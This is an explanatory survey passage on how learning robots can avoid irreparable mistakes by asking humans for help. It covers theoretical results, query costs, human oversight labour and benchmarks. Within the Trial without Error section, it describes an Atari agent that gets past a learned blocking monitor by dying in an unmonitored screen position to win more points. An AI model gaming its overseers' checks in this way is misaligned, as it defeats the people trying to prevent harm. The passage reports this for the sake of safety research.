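| Alerts followed by successful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy sent fewer alerts, and the robot explored more ground. Workload was highest without alerts, probably because the operators had to keep watching the robot while they checked the images. Several participants said alerts spared them this constant monitoring. The robot also recovered slightly faster with the learned policy than with the fixed rule, but that difference could be due to chance.

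The training reward depends on the area explored and on whether alerts lead to progress, so a collision with a person would affect the reward only if it slowed the robot down. If an alert comes late, this robot loses some time, and the operator can usually get it moving again. But a robot at a workbench that waits for signs of trouble may already have crushed someone's hand by the time it asks.

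## Can a learner avoid irreparable mistakes while it is still learning?

Asking for help at the first sign of trouble protects a robot only if the trouble starts small. Some mistakes come without warning and are irreparable, so the learner has to avoid them without ever having experienced them.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a robot arm has to operate a press with two unlabelled buttons. One button starts production, which earns the arm one point at every later step. The other destroys the press, and the arm earns nothing from then on. The arm has never pressed either button and has no other information about them.

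Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The arm has a 50 per cent chance of ruin if it presses either button, and it never produces anything if it presses neither. A better learning algorithm can't improve these odds, because the two possible worlds look the same until the arm has made its choice. If it chooses wrongly, its regret relative to a helper who knows the right button is T − 1 points over T steps, so its average loss per step doesn't shrink over time.

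Most learning algorithms with proven performance try every action and keep the ones that work. This method suits a computer game that restarts after every defeat, but at the press it guarantees that the arm will eventually push the wrong button.

### What endless exploration does to an agent

One common goal in learning theory is *asymptotic optimality*. In its strong form, the agent's expected future reward must approach the best still achievable from its current position, in every environment that a computer program could simulate. Judging the agent only from its current position makes this goal much weaker. Once the press is destroyed, doing nothing is as good as any other action, so the arm counts as optimal.

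Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that strong asymptotic optimality is also a dangerous goal. For any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either see the event happen or reach a point where it can no longer bring the event about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can't destroy itself.

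An agent has to keep trying everything if it can never rule out that some neglected behaviour has become better than its current one. If one of the things it keeps trying has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of survival is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.7 per cent after 500, and it tends to zero as the attempts continue.

The proof assumes that the agent can't earn almost the maximum reward forever, since it could then stop exploring. It also applies to an agent that runs forever and treats every computable environment as possible. A factory arm works for a limited number of years, and its designer can rule out most strange environments in advance, so the theorem can't be used to predict what will happen to a particular robot. But it is a good reason not to design a robot to become optimal in whatever environment it is placed.

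Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a helper. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when the expected information gain from exploring is higher. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the helper, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero.

### Four assumptions that make learning possible

Every method with a useful guarantee needs an assumption that excludes the Heaven or Hell problem or gives the learner a way around it. The table applies the main assumptions to the press.

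| Assumption | How it helps at the press | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every mistake is recoverable | The arm can try both buttons | A mistake injures someone |
| The learner knows a safe policy or the safety rule | The arm already knows a safe button | Nobody has established what is safe here |
| Doing nothing is safe | The arm can leave both buttons alone | Waiting is itself dangerous |
| A helper can answer | The arm can ask which button to press | The helper is absent or wrong |

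Learning theorists often make the first assumption by resetting the learner at regular intervals or requiring that it can get from any state to any other. A simulator meets both conditions, which is one reason to do as much training there as possible, but the learner will still face unfamiliar situations once it works among people.

If the learner knows a safe policy, it can explore cautiously around it. Algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes, which limit the expected safety cost, often need this policy to stay below the limit by a known amount. Liaw and Plaut point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) that these methods generally also assume a maximum violation per step. Together, the two assumptions let the learner explore aggressively some of the time.

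For example, suppose the limit is an average cost of 0.05 per step, the safe policy averages 0.01, and no action can have a cost above 1. The learner can then take any action on 4 per cent of its steps, because 0.96 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 1 is still below 0.05. This is a sensible way to learn if a cost of 1 stands for a scratched workpiece, but if it stands for a crushed hand, the designer would have to lower the limit so far that the learner could hardly explore.

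Another method starts from a few actions known to be safe and extends them gradually. In an invented example, an arm must not press on a force sensor with more than 100 newtons. It presses at 10 centimetres per second and measures 40 newtons. If the force can rise by at most 3 newtons for each additional centimetre per second, the arm can safely try any speed up to 30 centimetres per second. If it then measures only 60 newtons at that speed, it can go up to about 43. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause developed such a method in 2016 using *Gaussian processes*, which are statistical models that estimate an unknown quantity from nearby measurements and give a margin of error that grows with the distance from those measurements. The learner enters a new state only if the estimate is safe even after subtracting the margin and the learner can return to a state already known to be safe.

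This works well when a force changes smoothly and the arm can measure it before it becomes dangerous. It can't solve the Heaven or Hell problem, because neither button has a slightly dangerous version to try first. A shield avoids that difficulty for collisions by using a physical model instead of trial and error, but that model doesn't cover what the buttons do.

### Pessimism as a reason to ask

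A learner with a helper still has to decide when to ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) derives this decision from the learner's beliefs about the world. The agent is *Bayesian*, meaning it assigns a probability to each possible model of the world and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It then plans for the worst of the models it considers most probable.

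Suppose an arm finds an unfamiliar switch and considers three models possible:

| What the switch does | Probability | Reward for using it | Reward for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up the conveyor | 90% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Drops a suspended load | 8% | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An ordinary agent would use the switch, because the expected reward is about 0.92. The pessimistic agent considers models from the most to the least probable until their total probability reaches β, a setting between 0 and 1. At β = 0.85 it considers only the first model, so it uses the switch too. At β = 0.95 it also considers the second, in which using the switch earns only 0.05, so it prefers to leave the switch alone, which earns 0.6 in the worst case.

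Before acting, the agent compares this 0.6 with what the helper might achieve. A forum post by michaelcohen (2020) with the same title describes the procedure. The agent samples one model of the world and one model of the helper from its beliefs, then uses them to calculate the helper's expected reward. If that reward exceeds 0.6 by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers. An arm that believes the helper knows the switch will therefore often let the helper decide, and the arm will learn from the result.

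Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, this agent earns at least as much as the helper, while its probability of deferring tends to zero. They also prove a safety guarantee. For a suitable set of models and a high enough β, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent will never take an action that immediately causes a given event unless a helper's action has already caused it.

To get this protection, a designer needs to know only an upper limit on how hard it would be for a computer to check whether the event has occurred, and doesn't have to define the event itself. This is an advantage over a shield or a written safety rule, which covers only the harms someone has specified.

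But the protection ends once the event has occurred. If the helper drops a load once, the theorem no longer protects against the agent dropping another. The theorem also covers only actions that immediately cause the event. The designer can treat "an action that will probably cause an accident later" as a separate event, but this may be harder to check and so require a higher β.

Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, objects that an agent with a high enough β to be safe might always defer and so be useless. Cohen says only that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be at that level. Taken literally, Shah's objection contradicts the theorem, because the probability of deferring tends to zero. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts to act, which could take longer than the factory arm's working life.

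The agent is also impossible to run in practice, as Cohen acknowledges, because it would have to track a vast number of world models and plan in each of them. An approximation might lose the safety guarantee. The theorem also requires the true world to be among the agent's models.

### Learning more than the helper knows

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a stronger performance result in a much smaller setting. The learner can delegate an action to a helper to avoid traps, which are states it can't recover from. The set of possible worlds is finite, and each is a Markov decision process with finitely many states. According to Kosoy, no earlier work had proved a regret bound for a learner that avoids traps with human help.

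According to Plaut and colleagues, a learner can approach the best possible performance with a helper that usually does worse, as long as the helper takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Suppose a cautious operator takes a fast but safe route in one handover out of 100 and a slow one otherwise. After 300 handovers, the learner has a 95 per cent chance of having seen the fast route. Since the operator never takes a fatal action, the learner can conclude that the fast route is safe in that state and use it more often.

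This argument fails if the person sometimes makes mistakes, because one careless demonstration can make a fatal action look safe. The finite number of states is also a strong restriction. With enough time, the learner could ask about every state, whereas a camera above a workbench may never record exactly the same scene twice.

### Learning from similar situations

To handle situations that never repeat, Plaut and colleagues replace beliefs about possible worlds with an assumption about similarity. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the learner at each step receives an input x, a list of n numbers describing the situation. It either acts by itself or asks the helper, who shows the action they would take.

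Here μ_t(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids an irreparable mistake at step t. Regret is the difference between the helper's product of these chances over all steps and the learner's:

R_T = μ₁(x₁, helper's action) × … × μ_T(x_T, helper's action) − μ₁(x₁, y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

If the helper has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through a million steps safely and the learner has a 98.9 per cent chance, the regret is 0.01. The learner never observes these probabilities, since we can see only whether an accident happened. It learns only from the helper's answers.

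The similarity assumption is called *local generalization*. If the helper chose an action in situation x′, using the same action in situation x changes the chance of avoiding disaster by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

compared with the action the helper would choose in x. The constant L is the same for all situations, and the learner doesn't need to know it.

Suppose the situation is the distance between the gripper and a hand, and L is 0.5 per metre. If the helper approved a movement at 40 centimetres, the learner can copy it at 42 centimetres with at most 0.5 × 0.02, or one percentage point, of additional risk. That is far more than the 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ or so that the machine-safety limit allows per action. With this L, the assumption can guarantee additional risk that low only if the two distances differ by no more than about a tenth of a nanometre. The actual risk may be much lower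 than the bound, but that doesn't follow from the assumption.

How similar two situations are also depends on the numbers used to describe them. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, the two spots are close in size but differ sharply in risk. They argue that a better description would place the spots further apart, and that the learner needs to know only the distances between situations under that description, not the description itself.

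This is still a demanding requirement. A metal bowl and a plastic one may look the same in camera images, in which case no calculation on the images can tell them apart. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the equivalent of a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The monitor in the vision-based robot study missed almost every failed prediction.

### Why a few queries aren't enough

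Even with local generalization, a learner that rarely asks for help can be almost certain to cause a disaster. Plaut and colleagues prove this by constructing a world in which each answer gives the learner very little information.

Suppose the input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner has two actions. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a separate coin toss determines which action is perfectly safe in each. The other action carries a small risk, which rises from zero at the edges of the section to a peak in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

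If L is 1, the peak risk is 1 in 20,000 and the average risk of a wrong action is 1 in 40,000. Now let the learner work for a million steps and ask 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never contain a question, and in those the learner can only guess. It is wrong on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of avoiding disaster is roughly

e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000

The helper, who knows the safe action everywhere, runs no risk at all.

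The proof uses more sections than the learner has questions, so the learner cannot ask about all of them. It also uses fewer sections than steps, because with as many sections as steps, each wrong action would be so nearly safe that the learner would have a reasonable chance of surviving. Such a number always exists if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. As the horizon grows, the regret of any such learner approaches 1 in the worst case, even if the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

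On a real workbench, a sensible helper follows some kind of pattern instead of acting on coin tosses. The theorem shows that a guarantee has to assume such a pattern. The usual measure of how complicated the pattern can be is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which the possible policies allow every combination of two actions. If the helper always stops the arm when a hand is closer than some unknown distance, the VC dimension is 1. In the world of coin tosses, it grows without limit as the number of sections grows.

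### The algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The positive result assumes that the learner knows a set of policies that includes the helper's. A finite VC dimension is enough for this set only if the inputs vary enough that no small group of them becomes too likely. If the inputs can be arbitrary, the set needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that even the simple rule about an unknown distance fails.

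At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the helper and gives less weight to every policy that would have chosen a different action.
2. If it hasn't asked, it selects a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar earlier input for which the helper chose that same action.
4. If that input is too far away, it asks the helper. Otherwise, it carries out the action.

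The learner needs both the random questions and the distance check. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, but without the distance check, one of those few mistakes could be fatal. The distance check keeps each mistake small, because the learner takes an action only if the helper chose it in a similar situation.

For a million steps in one dimension, leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm asks a random question on one step in ten. It makes about 100 mistakes on the other steps, each of which adds at most 0.0001 to the risk if L is 1. The regret is therefore about 100 × 0.0001, or 0.01. The general bounds are

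regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1)) and queries ≈ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The regret falls as the planned horizon T grows, even though it measures total risk, because the learner is stricter about unfamiliar inputs when it expects to work for longer. In one dimension, extending the horizon from a million steps to a billion would reduce the regret from 0.01 to 0.001. The number of queries would rise from 100,000 to about 32 million, but their share of the steps would fall from 10 per cent to 3.

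### From one dimension to ten

A single number rarely describes a situation at a workbench, since the positions of two hands and a gripper alone take nine numbers. The table compares the bounds for one and ten dimensions over a million steps, again without constants and logarithms. It includes the bounds from the 2025 follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
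|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm: queries | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Original algorithm: regret | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Follow-up: queries | 31,600 | 534,000 |
| Follow-up: regret | 0.03 | 0.5 |

In one dimension, the follow-up allows about 32 mistakes that each raise the risk by at most 0.001, so it needs about a third as many queries as the original algorithm and has about three times the regret. Regret here is the sum of the additional risks at each step. The original algorithm has the same bound on this sum as on the product.

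In ten dimensions, both algorithms ask questions on most steps and still have a useless bound. Covering a line of length 1 with points 0.1 apart takes about ten points, but covering a ten-dimensional unit cube at the same spacing takes about ten billion. The learner can't ask that many questions, so it has to accept earlier answers from situations much less similar to the current one.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the regret bound for the original algorithm also contains a factor of log T, which is about 14 for a million steps. With this factor, and all other constants set to 1, the bound is 0.14 in one dimension and above 7 in ten. The ten-dimensional bound is uninformative, since two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and it would fall below 1 only after more than 10⁴¹ steps.

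A robot arm that acts five times a second completes a million steps in about seven eight-hour shifts. Over that time, the original algorithm would ask a question every two seconds on average in one dimension. A robot that asked this often wouldn't be usable, but the result is important because it proves that a learner can stay safe while asking for help on an ever smaller share of steps. Plaut and colleagues say that their follow-up algorithm isn't ready for practical use either. They suggest starting with existing recordings of the helper's behaviour, so that the learner doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation.

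### When an action changes what comes next

The original result compares the learner and the helper on the same sequence of inputs and covers only whether the learner avoids disaster, which leaves a gap for robots. A robot arm that puts a part in the wrong place then faces different situations from those the helper would have faced, and it also has to complete its task.

The 2025 follow-up covers Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret compares the rewards that the learner and the helper would each collect from the same starting state. If the learner ends up in Hell while the helper reaches Heaven, the learner's regret therefore includes the reward it lost by entering Hell, even if it acts optimally from then on.

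Plaut and colleagues obtain the result by converting one problem into another in three stages:

1. They start with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer at every step, and let it ask on only a random share of steps. The number of mistakes rises as this share falls.
2. They add the distance check, which makes each mistake small enough to limit the total risk of disaster.
3. They prove that any algorithm with such a limit also earns nearly as much reward as the helper, without any further change.

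The last stage is surprising, because avoiding disaster isn't usually enough to do a job well. The proof works because the algorithm's bound holds for every definition of disaster that satisfies local generalization, and one such definition is "ending up in worse situations than the helper would".

Suppose that, over a run of a million steps, replacing the helper's actions with the learner's changes the probabilities of what happens next by a total of at most 0.03. At any step, the learner is then at most 3 percentage points less likely than the helper to be in any given set of good situations. If each step earns between 0 and 1 points, being in worse situations loses at most 3 per cent of a million points, or 30,000. The loss from choosing worse actions in those situations is small by comparison.

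The bound on lost reward is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the horizon and n is the number of dimensions. When T is one million, the bound is about 31,600 points out of a possible million in one dimension and 534,000 in ten. As a share of the possible reward, the bound tends to zero as the horizon grows, but extremely slowly in ten dimensions. The proof also assumes that the learner observes the complete state.

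Unlike Kosoy's learner, this one can't be expected to outperform its helper, because it never uses rewards and learns only from the helper's actions. If the helper is careless, low regret means the learner is about equally careless. The helper must also follow a fixed policy, which rules out someone who answers differently at the end of a long shift.

### Declining to act

A learner without a helper may still have the option of doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut (first released October 2025) study a learner whose existing policy works well in familiar situations but may be disastrous elsewhere. At each step, the learner either abstains, which earns 0 points, or *commits*, which means following the policy. Committing earns at most 1 point, but the possible loss has no limit.

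Liaw and Plaut again assume that rewards change gradually. The policy earns a positive reward at the most familiar input, and the learner can lose at most L × r by committing at a distance r from that input. They use this to show that caution is necessary. A learner that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite.

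Caution doesn't help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose all inputs are at a distance of T. In one possible world, committing always earns 1 point, and in another it loses LT − 1 points. A learner that never commits misses T points in the good world, while committing even once in the bad world loses about LT. This is close to the Heaven or Hell problem, except that the learner can stay outside and earn nothing.

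Between these extremes, their algorithm commits only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops committing in parts of that region where the data show that committing does harm. If inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret per step tends to zero. As with the distance check, the regret bound gets much worse in higher dimensions.

The size of the trusted region depends on how much loss the designer will accept, and it grows with the horizon, so the largest possible single loss grows too. Averaged over a long run, that loss becomes negligible. Averaging makes sense for money but not for injuries, because later safe steps don't help a worker whose hand the arm has crushed. For such harm, the designer would need a separate limit on the size of the region.

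### Mistakes or needless abstentions

Abstaining does little harm in a strange situation but wastes time in an ordinary one. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study this trade-off for a learner that answers yes or no to each case or abstains. Most cases may be ordinary ones, drawn independently from the same distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of unusual cases, and the learner can't tell which is which. A wrong answer always counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the case was ordinary.

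Suppose a robot predicts whether its gripper can hold each parcel. It has held a 5-kilogram parcel and dropped a 9-kilogram one, and the next weighs 7 kilograms. If the robot knows that many ordinary parcels weigh between 5 and 9 kilograms, it needs to find out whether it can hold them, so it guesses. If hardly any do, this parcel is probably unusual, and the robot can abstain.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds for this approach when the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases. For a rule with a single unknown limit, such as the parcel's maximum weight, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes in a million cases and, on average, no more than two needless abstentions, however many unusual parcels the adversary inserts.

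Without that knowledge, the learner has to make more mistakes or abstain more often. The table shows the trade-off for a million cases and a VC dimension of 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. It applies when the adversary chooses the unusual cases in advance.

| Mistakes | Needless abstentions, Yu and Blanchard | Needless abstentions, Blanchard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 464,000 | 100,000 |
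| 100 | 215,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The general trade-off in the last column is T^α mistakes against d × T^(1−α) needless abstentions, where d is the VC dimension and the designer chooses α. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. Reducing mistakes by a factor of ten therefore increases needless abstentions by a factor of ten.

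These are ordinary mistakes, such as a dropped parcel, and the methods learn from them because each wrong guess rules out many of the remaining possibilities. It is acceptable for a robot to drop 48 parcels in a million, but not to crush 48 hands. For irreparable mistakes, the relevant end of the trade-off is where the expected number of mistakes over the whole run is well below one.

Yu and Blanchard show that, for any learner, an adversary can choose the cases so that either the learner's expected number of mistakes over the whole run is at least 1/32 or it needlessly abstains in at least half of all cases. In a run of a million cases, a learner with fewer than 1/32 expected mistakes could therefore have to abstain needlessly 500,000 times. Yu and Blanchard mention human review as one response to an abstention, and a person would then have to review every one.

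## What do frequent queries cost the people who answer them?

At 30 seconds each, reviewing 500,000 needless abstentions would take a person about 4,200 hours, or two working years. The reviews are worth that time only if they prevent enough harm, which depends on how often the person gets the answer right.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose a robot causes harm with probability p if it acts alone, and with probability e if it follows the helper's answer. The harm costs C and a query costs c, mostly in the helper's time. Acting alone then has an expected cost of pC, and asking has an expected cost of c + eC. Asking is cheaper only if

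c + eC < pC, which means p − e > c/C

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm is unsure which way round to insert a part, and a wrong guess ruins a workpiece worth $50. The helper earns $30 an hour and needs 30 seconds to answer, so a query costs $0.25, or 0.5 per cent of the cost of a wrong guess (c/C). Asking saves money on average if the helper's error rate is more than half a percentage point below the robot's.

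| Who decides | Chance of a ruined workpiece | Cost of the query | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 2% | – | $1.00 |
| Rested helper | 0.5% | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Tired helper | 1.5% | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Exhausted helper | 2.5% | $0.25 | $1.50 |

The tired helper still makes fewer mistakes than the robot, but the difference only just covers the cost of the helper's time.

If the harm is an injury that costs $1 million, c/C falls to one in four million. The price of the helper's time then hardly matters, so the robot should ask whenever the helper is even slightly more reliable than it is. But if e is larger than p, asking makes things worse however cheap it is. When the possible harm is serious, the main problem with an unnecessary query is therefore that it may tire the helper and make later answers less reliable.

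The error rate in the formula has to be measured on the cases in which the robot asks for help. A helper who is right 99.5 per cent of the time overall may do much worse when the robot asks because of glare on its camera image, since the helper sees the same image. The formula also leaves out what happens while the robot waits, which can matter more than the effort of answering.

### Four hours of blocking bad actions

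In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured how much human labour it takes to stop a learner from making a particular mistake during training. They defined one outcome as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. A person watched every frame of the slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions took over the blocking for the rest of the training.

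This network prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. When Saunders and colleagues gave the agent a large penalty for each catastrophe but didn't block it, catastrophes became rarer but never stopped. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting, since an agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops seeing examples of it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

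The method had less success in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. The agent can score more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats the first level, which is easier than the second. An early version of the network blocked the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for its pursuer to kill it. The network presumably had too few examples of that position, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight.

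Some of the network's errors came from mistakes by the people who labelled its training data. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the network, then trained it again. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. A wrong answer during training can do far more damage than a wrong answer about a single action, because the network repeats the mistake for as long as it is in use.

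### Why a safer learner takes longer to supervise

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour with a simple formula:

time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 frames, and the network needed 120 examples of such attempts, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of uninterrupted watching, or about 330 eight-hour days. The better the agent already behaves, the more harmless frames the person has to watch for each useful example.

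Their estimate for a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, is at least a year. The catastrophe there would be walking off a ledge, and learning algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with ledges. At 0.8 seconds per frame, watching them all would take about two and a half years without a break.

In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) estimate that supervising all of the Space Invaders training would take 125 hours of human labour. They also report that labelling 40,000 frames took four hours, and at that rate the 5 million frames of training would take 500 hours. The two figures may differ by a factor of four because the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame. By either figure, handing supervision over to the network saved most of the work.

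Overseeing the agent in these experiments was easier than overseeing a robot at a workbench, because the researchers chose catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment and could slow the game down. A robot arm that chooses an action every 200 milliseconds would have to work at a quarter of its speed to give someone 0.8 seconds to judge each action. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the person take a break whenever the agent is far from danger, but the system would then need a way to call the person back in time.

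### Letting the robot call the helper

Researchers in *imitation learning*, where a robot learns by copying a person, had already been working on this problem. In DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), the robot acts and an expert labels the situations it reaches with the right action. This teaches the robot to recover from its own mistakes, but the expert has to label a great many situations. HG-DAgger (2019) reduces the labelling by letting the expert decide when to step in, but the expert still has to watch all the time.

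Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger (2016) lets the robot decide when to hand control to the expert. A second model predicts whether the robot's next action would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold, and if so, the expert takes over. Control can switch back and forth when the prediction stays close to the threshold. LazyDAgger (2021) therefore keeps the expert in control until the robot is clearly doing better, which reduced switches by an average of 60 per cent in three simulated tasks.

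ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021) lets the designer specify how often the robot should call for help. The robot calls when a situation is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail, and it sets the thresholds for both from recent experience to keep the number of calls near the target. Ten people tested it by supervising three robots while playing a memory game. Compared with the next best method, the robots' performance was 80 per cent higher and the people's was 58 per cent higher. The study was small, but it is unusual in measuring how the interruptions affected the helpers' other work.

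### Fixed budgets and different kinds of questions

A robot with a target query rate can still sometimes ask too much. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the robot a fixed number of queries. The robot asks only if its performance has got worse or has not improved for a set number of steps. It must also have queries left, and enough time must have passed since the last one. They tested the rule on a simulated arm that learns to pick up a cube.

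| When the robot asks | Final success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0 |
| Always | 100% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 0.66 |

The new rule needed half as many queries as always asking, but so did asking at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task is very simple, so the timing of the robot's questions makes little difference. They expect the rule to help more in complicated tasks and to spare operators tiring bursts of questions, but they did not measure fatigue.

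A fixed query budget also creates a safety problem, because this robot carries out its own action when it has run out of queries or has asked too recently. That is acceptable when the robot is handling a cube, but near people it would need to stop instead, and the designer would have to account for the lost work.

Choosing a bin takes a person much less effort than demonstrating a new movement, but a simple count of queries weights them equally. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assigns separate costs to asking a person for a preference, asking them to teach a skill, and asking them to do the task. Its planner chooses requests based on the whole list of upcoming tasks.

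Suppose packing a mug takes the person 10 units of effort, teaching the robot to pack mugs takes 50, and each mug the robot then packs takes 2. Packing n mugs takes 10n units if the person does it and 50 + 2n if the person teaches the robot, so teaching takes less effort when there are at least seven mugs. A planner that considers only the next mug would never ask for a lesson. Vats and colleagues treat this as a version of a well-known logistics problem, in which a company decides where to open warehouses to serve its customers. Lessons correspond to warehouses, and the tasks they make possible to customers. Fast algorithms can find a plan whose total effort is within a known factor of the minimum.

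The planner also allows for failed lessons. If it starts by estimating a 50 per cent chance that the robot will learn a skill, three failed lessons could lower that estimate to 20 per cent, and the planner may then leave such tasks to the person. Compared with the best alternative, total cost was 12 to 20 per cent lower in simulations and 23 per cent lower with a real robot at a conveyor belt. Those savings depend on the costs the researchers assigned to each request. Vats and colleagues cite Racca and others, who argue that robots that pick the most informative questions can tire their teachers, because such questions are often difficult and jump from one subject to another.

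### A benchmark that charges for help

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five AI models that process images and text can plan a robot's work safely, for example by moving a power strip away before watering a plant. In the main comparisons, the models could also ask a human for help. The penalty is 100 points for each ordinary action, 10,000 for each request for help, and another 10,000 for a run that ends unsafely or without completing the task.

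With these costs, c/C is 1. Since p − e can't exceed 1, a call for help can at best break even, and only if it turns certain failure into certain success. Surprisingly, the option to call for help still lowered the average cost of electrical tasks by 13.5 to 27.5 per cent. Calls that at best break even can't explain this drop on their own. One model, Qwen 7B, never asked for help in these tasks, yet its share of safely completed runs rose from 16 to 37 per cent when the option was on its list of actions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding an action to the list affects a model's plans even if the model doesn't use it, but they don't explain why.

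The results differed for tasks with a knife near a person, where no model ended a run safely without the help option.

| Model | Safely completed, without and with the option | Average cost, without and with the option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0%, 88% | 10,200, 10,750 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0%, 44% | 10,100, 5,800 |

GPT-4o asked for help often, which made its runs much safer but gave it a slightly higher penalty total than GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o failed in 12 per cent of its runs, while GPT-4o mini left more than half of its runs unsafe or incomplete. Failures account for about 5,600 of GPT-4o mini's 5,800 penalty points, so it can hardly have asked for help at all.

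The ranking depends on the penalty for a failure. If the penalty were 10,600 points instead of 10,000, the option would no longer raise GPT-4o's total. If it were 100,000 points, the option would reduce the total from about 100,200 to 21,550. Even 100,000 points seems low compared with the penalty for one call if a failure can mean a cut hand.

In 100 runs of a fruit-cutting task, GPT-4o asked for help in 88 and finished safely in 80 of those, but 80 of its 168 calls for help were repeats. The repeats came from 28 runs, and in 20 of these the robot also had trouble planning its movements, which the simulated assistance was not meant to fix. In a run of another task, GPT-4o called seven times and still didn't finish. GPT-4o mini recognised the danger to the person in all 100 of its fruit-cutting runs but never asked for help, and every run ended unsafely.

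All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may know better when to ask. The simulated assistance is also never tired or late.

### What interruptions do to answers

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught simple concepts to a humanoid robot. Depending on the version, the robot asked a question at every turn, only under certain conditions, only when the teacher invited questions, or never. The teachers preferred every version with questions to the one without, and the robot learned better when it asked them. But the teachers found constant questions annoying, and some said they had stopped thinking or lost track of what they were teaching. This suggests that frequent questions can raise e as well as c.

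There is more evidence from hospitals, where monitors interrupt nurses all day. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded about 5,000 alarms. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses who had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours took longer to respond to the next one. The study can't prove that the alarms caused the delay, since nurses with many alarms may also have been busier, but a person helping a robot could also be slowed by both frequent queries and other work.

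An example with invented numbers shows how asking more questions can increase harm. A helper answers 200 difficult queries per shift with an error rate of 0.5 per cent. The robot makes another 800 easier decisions alone and gets 0.6 per cent of them wrong. Together they make an expected 1 + 4.8 = 5.8 mistakes per shift. If the robot also asked about the easier decisions and the helper stayed just as accurate, the total would fall to 5. But if the extra work raised the helper's error rate to 0.8 per cent, the total would rise to 8.

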